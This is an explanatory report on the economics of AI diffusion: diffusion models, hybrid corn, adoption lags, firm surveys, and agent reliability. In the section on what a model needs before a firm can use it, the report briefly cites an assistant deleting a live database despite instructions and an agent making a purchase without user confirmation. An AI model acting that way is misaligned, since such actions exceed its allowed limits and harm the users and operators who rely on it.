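# What Limits the Speed at Which Industries Adopt General-Purpose AI

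## How a new technology spreads through an economy

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) set out these three traits and brought the term into wide use among economists. Historical examples include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet (US National Science Board, 2018, *General Purpose Technologies*). AI fits the description because law firms, hospitals and software companies use the same language models, new versions arrive every few months, and the firms that use them devise their own products and procedures.

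The third trait matters most for speed. An electric motor or a language model does little for a firm until somebody works out how to use it there. Economists call this work co-invention, meaning the inventing that users must do in their own processes and products to make a general-purpose technology worthwhile. Co-invention usually also requires complementary investment, meaning the spending on data, software, training and reorganisation without which the technology yields little. A general-purpose technology can therefore improve for years while the economy around it hardly changes.

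### From invention to diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI's economic effects on a sequence of four stages. Invention is the development of a new method or capability, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with a built-in model. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the process by which use spreads across an economy and deepens.

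Progress at each stage is measured differently. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks, products with uplift studies (experiments on whether people do better work with the product than without it), early adoption with surveys, and the later adaptation of the economy with economic statistics. Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, passing the bar exam, a benchmark, does not show that a model will be useful to lawyers, because their daily work is not answering exam questions. The stages also feed back into one another. Narayanan's example is the self-driving car, which had to learn on real roads and took decades.

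Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every stage has a speed limit, so AI's transformative effects will take decades. They present this as a worldview and a median forecast, without probabilities. Someone who expects AI to transform industries in five years can still use the same four stages but assign them shorter durations.

Diffusion has two dimensions, breadth and depth, which a single adoption figure does not separate. Breadth is how many firms use a technology at all, and depth is how much of their work they use it for. Narayanan's slides, whose figures are now old, compare an estimate that 40% of US adults were using generative AI with an estimate that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Measured breadth also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. Suppose an industry has nine firms with ten workers each and one firm with 910, and only the large firm uses AI. The plain adoption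 rate is 10%, but the employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its workforce, is 91%. Neither rate measures how many of the 910 workers use AI.

### The contagion model and the threshold model

The share of potential users who have adopted a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Paul Geroski's survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* treats this curve as the central fact of the field and compares two leading explanations for it, the epidemic (or contagion) model and the probit (or threshold) model.

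In the contagion model, ignorance is what holds a technology back. Firms learn that it exists, what it does and how to work it from firms that already have it. Let S be the share of eventual users who have adopted so far. The chance that a remaining non-user switches in a given period is proportional to S, and non-users make up 1 − S of the total, so use grows as

dS/dt = bS(1 − S),

where b measures how readily contact with users turns into adoption. At the start there are few users to learn from, and at the end few non-users are left to convert. Growth peaks halfway, when S is 0.5.

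Rearranging the equation shows that the logarithm of the odds, ln(S/(1 − S)), rises by b every year. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and at 90% they are 9 to 1, a ratio of 81. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes ln(81)/b years, which is about 8.8 years when b is 0.5 and 4.4 years when b is 1. The earlier rise from 0.1% to 10% takes about 9.4 years when b is 0.5, so a technology can look like a failure for most of a decade even though it is spreading at the rate the equation predicts.

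The threshold model explains gradual adoption even when every firm knows about the technology. Firms differ in size, skills and line of work, so they stand to gain different amounts, and each adopts once its expected gain exceeds the cost. If F(c) is the share of firms whose expected gain is below the cost c, the share of adopters is 1 − F(c), which grows as c falls. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits the economist Paul David with showing how differences among adopters produce an S-shaped path, in a 1969 paper that long went unpublished.

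Suppose firms' gains from adopting a technology follow a bell curve with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $25,000, and the cost of adopting starts at $150,000 and falls by $10,000 a year. In the first year, only about 2% of firms find adoption worthwhile. As the cost approaches the mean, each further cut brings in more firms, and half have adopted after five years. Growth slows again as the cost reaches the lower tail of the curve, where few firms are left to adopt. If the cost had stopped falling at $120,000, adoption would have stopped at about 21%. In the contagion model, by contrast, use keeps growing even if the product and its price never change.

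The contagion and threshold models call for different remedies for slow adoption. If the contagion model is right, demonstration projects, published results and staff who move between firms can speed up adoption. Staff movement matters especially for tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often cannot fully explain. If the threshold model is right, an information campaign changes little, because the firms that hold back have already compared the costs with the benefits. A cheaper product, a version that suits smaller firms, or lower spending on whatever else the technology requires would help them. Pushing them to adopt sooner would cost more than it gained.

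Both models produce nearly the same curve, so researchers have to tell them apart by comparing the timing of adoption with the timing of its possible causes. Farm tractors are a good example of the threshold model. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, reviews work by Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri on why American farmers took so long to replace horses. Tractors arrived in 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell fastest before 1920, yet few farmers bought one in those years. Farm wages stayed flat until the mid-1930s and then climbed steeply until the end of the Second World War. Tractors, which save labour, spread quickly during that climb. A model of costs and wages fits the whole transition well without assuming that farmers lacked information.

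### Hybrid corn and industrial machinery

The classic measurement of adoption concerns hybrid corn, which is grown from seed produced by crossing specially inbred lines and which American farmers began to buy in quantity in the 1930s. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) set out to explain why some regions adopted it much earlier and faster than others. The dissertation behind the article fits S-curves to 31 states and 132 smaller districts, reducing each area's history to three numbers: an origin (the date at which hybrids reached 10% of their eventual share of acreage), a slope (the b of the contagion equation) and a ceiling (the eventual share). Griliches called the choice of curve somewhat arbitrary and used it only to summarise the data, so the good fit is not evidence for contagion. The last column of the table applies the ln(81)/b formula to the fitted slopes.

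| State | Origin | Slope (b) | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Much of the difference between states came from when suitable seed became available, not from farmers' reluctance. A corn hybrid that thrived in Iowa failed in Alabama, so breeders had to develop separate seed for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. The South had no satisfactory hybrids before the mid-1940s. On the fitted curves, Alabama reached 90% of its adoption ceiling about sixteen and a half years after Iowa. About twelve of those years, or roughly three quarters of the delay, came from Alabama's later start, because farmers there had to wait for usable seed.

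Once seed was on sale, profit explained most of the remaining variation in speed. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that hybrids yielded some 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. Farmers switched fastest on rich land, where the same percentage gain meant more bushels, and on large farms, where it meant more money. Griliches argued that a larger reward draws a quicker response, which is threshold reasoning, and that a larger difference takes less time to notice when harvests vary from year to year, which is a point about information. Profit can therefore speed up learning, so the two models overlap in practice. Farmers also tested hybrids before committing to them. Almost none planted all their corn acreage with hybrids the first time, so adoption spread across farms faster than it increased within each farm.

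Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes that profit drove the early adoption of hybrid corn. Sutch argues that hybrids offered no clear economic advantage to a farmer planting in 1936, even though they outyielded ordinary corn in nearly all of Iowa's field trials. He attributes the first farmers' decision to adopt to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still held a stake in it. Their neighbours then saw, during the droughts of 1934 and 1936, that one hybrid could survive where ordinary corn withered. Sutch also points out that the yield figures Griliches used to explain early adoption came from later years.

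That objection weakens the account of Iowa's pioneers more than it weakens the pattern across regions, where richer corn land still went with faster adoption. But Griliches conceded that poor corn land and poor people nearly always went together in the United States, so the regional pattern cannot fully separate the effect of profit from the effects of income or schooling. Breeders also kept improving hybrid corn, and by 1960 it covered 96.3% of the country's corn acreage, according to figures Sutch cites. When a technology keeps improving, its current adoption ceiling is a poor guide to how widely it will eventually be used.

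Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study, which Stokey also reviews, followed twelve innovations among the larger firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Unlike seed, which is cheap to try, nearly all of these innovations required buying heavy equipment. They took between 0.9 and 15 years to reach half the firms, and 7.8 years on average. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that cost more relative to a firm's assets spread more slowly. Mansfield's equation fits the data almost perfectly, but it estimates six numbers from twelve cases, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

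### Adoption lags across countries

Researchers have measured adoption much more extensively across countries. These studies define an adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

Nobody recorded most of these arrival dates, so the economists Comin and Hobijn inferred them from the shape of each country's output curve. Output from a newly arrived technology climbs steeply and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep in a given year probably started late. Their 2008 draft uses the tonnage of steam and motor ships to date adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method often fails because of noisy data, wars, or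 records that begin too late, and only 836 of 1,278 pairs of country and technology gave usable estimates. The mean adoption lag in the draft was 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) applied a closely related method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding renewable energy, electric vehicles and mobile networks. They found a mean lag of 41 years. The table compares some of their averages with those in the 2008 draft and includes the lag for the United States that the draft implies.

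| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag, 2008 estimates | Mean lag, 2026 estimates | US lag, 2008 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 119 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 51 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 | 15 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 | – |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | – | 37 | – |
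| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | – | 2 | – |

Adoption lags have shortened in both sets of estimates. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for every decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers did not start it. Fink and colleagues estimated that the lag fell by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented.

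Part of the decline is an artefact. The 2026 data end in 2023, so 4G, launched in 2009, cannot show a lag longer than 14 years, even if some countries take longer to adopt it. Both studies also cover only technologies that had already become important, which leaves out recent inventions that have not begun to spread. The figures for mobile networks count people within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. These networks are the only technologies in the sample invented after 1990, so the sharp acceleration that Fink and colleagues report for that period is based only on them.

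The cut-off affects the American figures less, because the United States had adopted every technology on the list well before the data ended. In the 2008 draft, the ten technologies invented before 1950 took between 2 and 57 years to reach the United States, and the five invented since took between 3 and 10. But short delays are not new, as the telephone shows, and solar power and electric vehicles show that adopting a recent invention can still take decades.

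Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that the adoption lags of rich and poor countries converged over two centuries, while the extent of use after arrival diverged. In the 2026 estimates, developing economies use the technologies they have adopted at 53% of the intensity of advanced economies on average, though mobile networks are an exception. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, report that technologies stop following the S-curve once the measure includes how heavily each adopter uses them.

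### What an average lag implies for AI

The 45-year average is an unreliable forecast for AI, and so is the almost immediate adoption implied by extending the downward trend. The average covers 166 countries, many of them poor, so it is a poor guide to industries in a leading economy. The spread around it is nearly as wide as the average itself. Differences between technologies account for 66% of the variation in the 2008 estimates and 58% in the 2026 ones, so a lag depends mostly on the particular technology, including its cost, what it replaces, and whether it first needs infrastructure such as track or wire. The lag also depends on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the road before 1900. The starting date for AI could be the first neural networks of the 1950s, the 2017 design behind today's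 language models, or the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and the choice changes the measured lag by more than half a century.

The bigger problem is that these studies mostly measure when a technology arrives. A chatbot reaches any country with an internet connection on the day of its release, so by that measure AI's lag is close to zero in much of the world. If AI is slow to change industries, the delay will come after it arrives, in depth of use and in co-invention. The corn and machinery studies are more relevant because they follow producers within one country, but farmers who bought hybrid seed kept growing corn in much the same way. The electrification of factories is a closer precedent, because owners had to rearrange their plants before they could profit from electric motors.

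## How fast firms are taking up AI

About a quarter of American businesses were using AI in late 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks nonfarm employers of every size whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The figures Goldman Sachs cited at the start of December were 25.0% of establishments using AI and 28.2% expecting to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

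A year earlier, the Bureau had added a more detailed supplement on AI to the survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers from November 2025 to January 2026 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or human resources, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Of the firms using AI, 57% did so in three or fewer of the 15 functions covered, most often in sales and marketing. Workers used AI in their own tasks in 23% of firms, which is more than 18% because some staff use AI in firms that have not adopted it for any function.

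About 117,000 businesses responded during the supplement, a response rate of roughly 10%. With so many responses, random error is small, but the result could still be biased if firms interested in AI were more willing to reply than others.

In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October, draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses conducted between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports the main result, that 32% of businesses used AI, up from 16% in the previous year's survey. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

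Company executives give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. An average of 69% of firms across the four countries used AI. Yet more than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. Even if the other 11% all worked at firms that used AI, at least 58% of firms were using it without their executives noticing an effect on productivity.

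### Why the surveys disagree

The widest disagreement is between surveys of the same country in the same few months. The table combines the Census supplement with two other American surveys that Allen (2026) compared in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Real-Time Population Survey questions individuals. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty questions executives and supplied the American answers for Yotzov and colleagues.

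| Survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census supplement | Businesses | Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
| Census supplement | Businesses | The same, employment-weighted | 32% |
| Census supplement | Businesses | Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, employment-weighted | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
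| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Firms using language models, employment-weighted | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Firms using any AI, employment-weighted | 78% |

Part of the spread arises because some estimates count every firm equally and others weight firms by employment. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and they employ about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. An unweighted rate therefore mostly reflects very small businesses, while an employment-weighted rate mostly reflects large ones, which use AI more.

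Allen thinks these differences account for a considerable share of the gap between the Census figure (18%) and the executives' figure (78%). The supplement suggests a smaller share, since weighting by employment raises the Census rate to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the rest must come from differences in the surveys' questions and respondents.

The wording of a survey question has a large effect on the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A factory whose marketing staff drafted advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. Allen reports that the rate rose by 159% among manufacturers and by 47% in professional services, where the line between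 producing the service and running the office is less clear. Comparing 2026 rates with those from before November 2025 therefore overstates growth.

Even the revised Census question may miss much of firms' AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by the economist Alexander Bick and four co-authors, uses the European Union's business survey as a comparison. That survey names eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. Applied to the 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025, the European pattern implies that about 34% used it for some purpose. With its revised question, the Census survey found half that share. Bick and his co-authors suspect that the list explains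 part of the gap. A manager who sees "speech recognition" on a list may remember the firm's transcription software, which a general question about AI may not bring to mind. The executives' survey also counts particular technologies, including text generation and visual content creation.

Respondents also differ in what they know and what they want to be true. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents to the Census survey said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Executives see more of the firm, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. Workers know whether they use AI themselves, even if their employer doesn't know.

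The Census figures seem too low. If 41% of workers use AI for work, the firms that employ them must account for at least 41% of employment, and for much more unless everyone in them uses it. The supplement's figure for firms whose workers use AI is also 41%, which would mean that almost everyone in those firms uses it. Either many workers overstate their use or many firms do not know about it. The two surveys cover slightly different workforces, but that is unlikely to explain so large a conflict.

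Spending records don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, reports in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that 46.6% of businesses in its data were paying for AI in January 2026. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and its count leaves out firms that use only free tools.

The Census survey is still the best source for the number of businesses using AI, though its figure is probably low. The worker survey is better for how many people use AI in their jobs. Allen sensibly treats the executives' 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work, since an executive who says the firm uses AI may have only one department in mind.

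### Industries and firm sizes

Information businesses, which include software, publishing and telecommunications, lead in both countries. In early May 2026, 39.7% of American firms in that sector used AI, compared with 19.8% of firms nationally, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. By December, the rate for computing and publishing firms, a narrower group, was above 60%.

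In the British government survey, information and communication had the highest adoption rate at 61%, followed by real estate at 45%, and finance and business services at 39% each. A separate business survey by the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, recorded rates of 58% in information and communication and 13% in construction in June 2026.

Office work seems to explain much of this ranking. In the Census supplement, firms were least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing, so even a manufacturer that has adopted AI probably uses it for office work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified millions of messages from ChatGPT's business customers and found documentation, technical computer work and communication among the most common tasks in every major industry. It also found that, among American public companies of similar size,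 those with more buildings and machinery per worker were generally less likely to buy the business version of ChatGPT. A consultancy and a retailer may use AI for similar tasks, but the consultancy has more of that work to do. The threshold model predicts this pattern, since firms with more to gain adopt first.

The differences look smaller among workers than among firms. Allen's figures imply that about 12% of manufacturers used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 30% of financial firms. In the survey of individuals, roughly 40% of manufacturing workers used generative AI at work, compared with 63% in finance. Many manufacturing workers are in large companies, which make up a small share of all firms, and some use AI without their employer's knowledge.

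Larger firms are more likely to use AI. In the Census data for May 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Between December and May, the rate rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In Britain, the ONS found that 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten.

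Large firms' lead in AI adoption is partly arithmetic. If each worker independently has a 5% chance of using AI, a firm with five workers has a 23% chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 250 workers is almost certain to have one. If one user is enough for a firm to count as an adopter, large firms will have higher adoption rates even when their workers are no more likely to use AI than anyone else.

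Large firms lead in surveys of AI adoption, but they do not have the same lead in measures of how intensively firms use it. Among British businesses that use AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees said they used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more, although large businesses were much more likely to be unsure. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among public companies with ChatGPT accounts, larger companies had fewer active users and messages per employee. The size of large firms' lead in surveys is therefore weak evidence of how far AI has changed their work.

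### What the growth in tokens measures

Company records can show how much customers use a product, something surveys measure poorly. Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations for their whole staff. Its total output, measured in tokens (words and fragments of words), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, output grew about fourfold.

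Together the two figures imply that about half of the growth in output came from organisations that were already customers in June 2025, which an adoption survey would have counted as users at both dates. If total output in June 2025 is set at 100, the total in March 2026 was about 700. The existing customers received all of the original 100 and about 400 of the 700, so they account for about 300 of the increase of 600. New customers account for the rest.

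Fourfold growth in tokens does not mean that AI does four times as much of these firms' work. A model that writes longer answers produces more tokens for the same request. An unread report adds as much to the total as a useful one of the same length. Staff who move from personal accounts or a competitor's product to the company workspace also raise the count, though they may be doing nothing new. Measuring depth as a share of work would require data on the hours or tasks involved, which token counts do not provide.

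The growth in use should also be interpreted cautiously because it accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, regardless of when they adopted the product. If firms were using more AI mainly because they were gradually learning to work with it, growth should have depended on how long each had owned the product. The study attributes the acceleration to developments that affected customers broadly. These could include new models or features, either of which could increase useful work, the length of answers, or both.

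The sample also skews toward large firms. The median public company with a ChatGPT Enterprise account had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies without one. OpenAI employed or paid all five of the study's authors. The data are still the best available evidence that use keeps increasing inside large firms after they adopt, but they are weak evidence about small businesses, which make up most firms in the economy.

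### Whether AI is spreading unusually fast

The best-known evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast is a comparison with personal computers and the internet in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI two years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and personal computers had reached about 20% three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981. However, the paper found that generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer when counting only use at work.

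The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer ignores price and how much people use each technology. A computer in the early 1980s was expensive, and few people bought one to use it only occasionally. Anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free within minutes. They think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer did when measured by hours of use.

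They object that access is not diffusion, since access means only that a worker could use AI. In November 2025, 78% of the American labour force worked at firms that executives described as using AI. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

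Rapid adoption can be real even when a low price drives it, since the threshold model predicts that cheap technologies spread sooner. But the low price covers only trying AI, and a firm that wants to rebuild its billing or customer service around a model still has to pay for that work. Generative AI also had the advantage of arriving after the computer and the internet, so most of its users already owned the equipment.

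If AI follows the contagion equation and every firm eventually uses it, the rise in the Census rate from 17% in November 2025 to 25% about a year later implies a slope b of about 0.5. In the ONS figures, use among British businesses with at least ten employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, which implies almost the same slope. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% of firms would take about nine years, close to the pace of hybrid corn in Kansas and Alabama.

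In the British government survey, use doubled in a year, which implies a slope of 0.9 and a transition of about five years. Two readings are too few to establish a curve, and assuming a lower ceiling would make every slope steeper. Still, on these assumptions, none of the three surveys shows firms taking up AI faster than Iowa's farmers took up hybrid corn.

Gallup's polling supports the view that employees are also using AI more often. A mid-2025 Gallup survey, cited by Allen, found that 8% used it daily. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that 16% of American employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter of 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, describes a separate Gallup study in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly.

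Large companies also report that they are extending AI beyond trials. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, in which 40% of organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. These agents carry out multi-step work with little direction. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports from the same survey that 44% of all organisations using AI were extending it across the enterprise, up from 38%.

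McKinsey's respondents are not typical of business as a whole. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered online in May and June 2026, and that 36% of them worked for organisations with revenues above $1 billion. The survey's term "scaling" covers anything from extending agents to a second department to using them across a whole company. The figures are lower within particular functions, with 12% of respondents scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. Among smaller organisations, the share scaling agents anywhere stayed at 22%, and the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

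British data show less deepening. The average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from about 1.4 to about 1.6 between September 2023 and June 2026. This is a crude measure, because a firm could use a single language model for half its work. But when the ONS began asking directly about the extent of use, only 10% of adopting businesses with at least ten employees said they used AI extensively. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) reports similarly limited use in a British Chambers of Commerce survey of nearly 700 firms. Over half used AI, mostly through tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and about one in ten had a system built for its own operations.

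The reply therefore holds for frequent users and large companies, where daily use, use of agents and token counts have all risen quickly. But most firms that have adopted AI still use it for a small part of their work, and Kemp reports that even frequent users mostly collaborate with colleagues as much as before. AI has reached individual users exceptionally fast, but there is much weaker evidence that it is changing whole firms as quickly.

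Firms' own forecasts point to more growth, though they have a short track record. The 25.0% adoption rate that the Census Bureau measured in late 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected the share of firms using AI to rise from 69% to 75% over three years. By that measure, few firms are left to adopt AI, so most of the remaining growth will have to come from existing users using it more.

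## Turning a capable model into a dependable product

Firms that have adopted AI mostly use it for a small part of their work, partly because a model that can do a task may not do it dependably. Benchmarks usually measure how often a model succeeds at tasks prepared for it. A firm that wants a model to handle its refunds also needs to know how bad the failures are and whether anyone would notice them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a model can do and what it does dependably the capability-reliability gap. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they describe it as a major barrier to building agents that automate real work.

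### What a model needs before a firm can use it

A language model already reads and writes well enough to handle refunds for an airline, but an agent doing that job also needs permission to look up bookings and issue payments, and working connections to the software that does both. That software keeps changing, and a working agent can break when a supplier renames a field or a database starts returning dates in another format.

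The agent also has to know how this airline treats its customers. The written policy covers some of that, but experienced staff know which exceptions a supervisor will allow and which complaints usually turn out to be serious. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, so developers cannot train a model on it. The airline has to write it down or correct the agent case by case.

Giving an agent access also lets it do damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two incidents from 2025. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These incidents illustrate the kind of damage an agent can do, but not how often current agents do it.

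### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the job. The chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. To finish 90% of 100-step jobs, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Real errors are rarely independent, and an agent can often correct them. The table keeps the average error rate at 1% per step and changes only the assumptions about independence and correction.

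| Assumption about errors | 100-step jobs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent and never corrected | 37% |
| Half of jobs have a 0.1% error rate per step, half have 1.9% | 53% |
| Nine jobs in ten have no errors, the tenth has a 10% error rate per step | 90% |
| Independent, but the agent repairs half of them | 61% |
| Independent, but the agent repairs nine in ten | 90% |

When errors are concentrated in a few difficult jobs, fewer jobs fail, because a job with five errors still counts as only one failure. An agent can also correct errors before they ruin a job, but this depends on whether it can detect them. When a programming agent breaks something, a failed test often shows where. When an agent refunds the wrong customer, there is no such test, and trying again does not bring the money back. The 37% figure is therefore too pessimistic for an agent that can test its work, but it may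 be about right for one that cannot.

### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

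Over those two years, the overall reliability score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and many had trouble when the same request was worded differently. Agents handled broken tools well. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

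The reliability score can stay flat while agents fail less, because the researchers designed it to be independent of accuracy. One component measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, it scores (2p − 1)². An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. This scoring makes some sense, because a manager can plan around an agent that always fails at a known task. But most firms would prefer the agent that usually succeeds, and a firm that looked only at the reliability score would miss the improvement.

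In recent models, stated confidence matches the average success rate much better than it used to. On GAIA, however, the models have not become noticeably better at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes. An agent's stated confidence may correctly show a firm that the agent succeeds 80% of the time without helping the firm identify which answers are wrong.

The study used one agent design for each of two benchmarks, and developers have since released stronger models. It is good evidence that reliability did not automatically keep pace with capability up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the best agents at the end of that year.

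### The cost of checking

A firm can use an unreliable model profitably if somebody checks its output cheaply. Let S be the value of the time the AI saves, K the cost of checking, e the share of outputs with an error, m the share of those errors that the checker misses, and L the average loss from a missed error. The AI pays only if

S > K + e × m × L.

The table applies this to a letter and a prescription, with invented figures.

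| | Drafting a letter | Prescribing a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved (S) | $30 | $15 |
| Checking, including corrections (K) | $5 | $12 |
| Outputs with an error (e) | 10% | 1% |
| Errors the checker misses (m) | 20% | 20% |
| Loss from a missed error (L) | $100 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss (e × m × L) | $2 | $100 |
| Net gain | $23 | −$97 |

The AI makes ten times as many errors in letters as in prescriptions, but only the letters are worth handing over because they are much quicker to check. A clerk can see most faults in a letter by reading it. To check a prescription properly, a doctor has to go through the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs, which takes nearly as long as choosing the drug. Because the AI saves so little time on prescriptions, its error rate on them would have to fall from 1% to 0.03% before the time saved made up for the errors.

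This calculation is unfair to the AI because it leaves out doctors' own mistakes. Suppose doctors working alone make equally harmful errors in 0.2% of prescriptions, the same share as the AI's errors that get past the checker. The losses from errors then cancel out, and the AI saves $3 per prescription. The AI and its checker together should therefore be judged by whether they do less harm than a doctor alone, which takes a long time to measure because errors are rare. If a system makes no errors in n trials, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.03% therefore takes about 10,000 error-free prescriptions, before anyone seeks legal approval.

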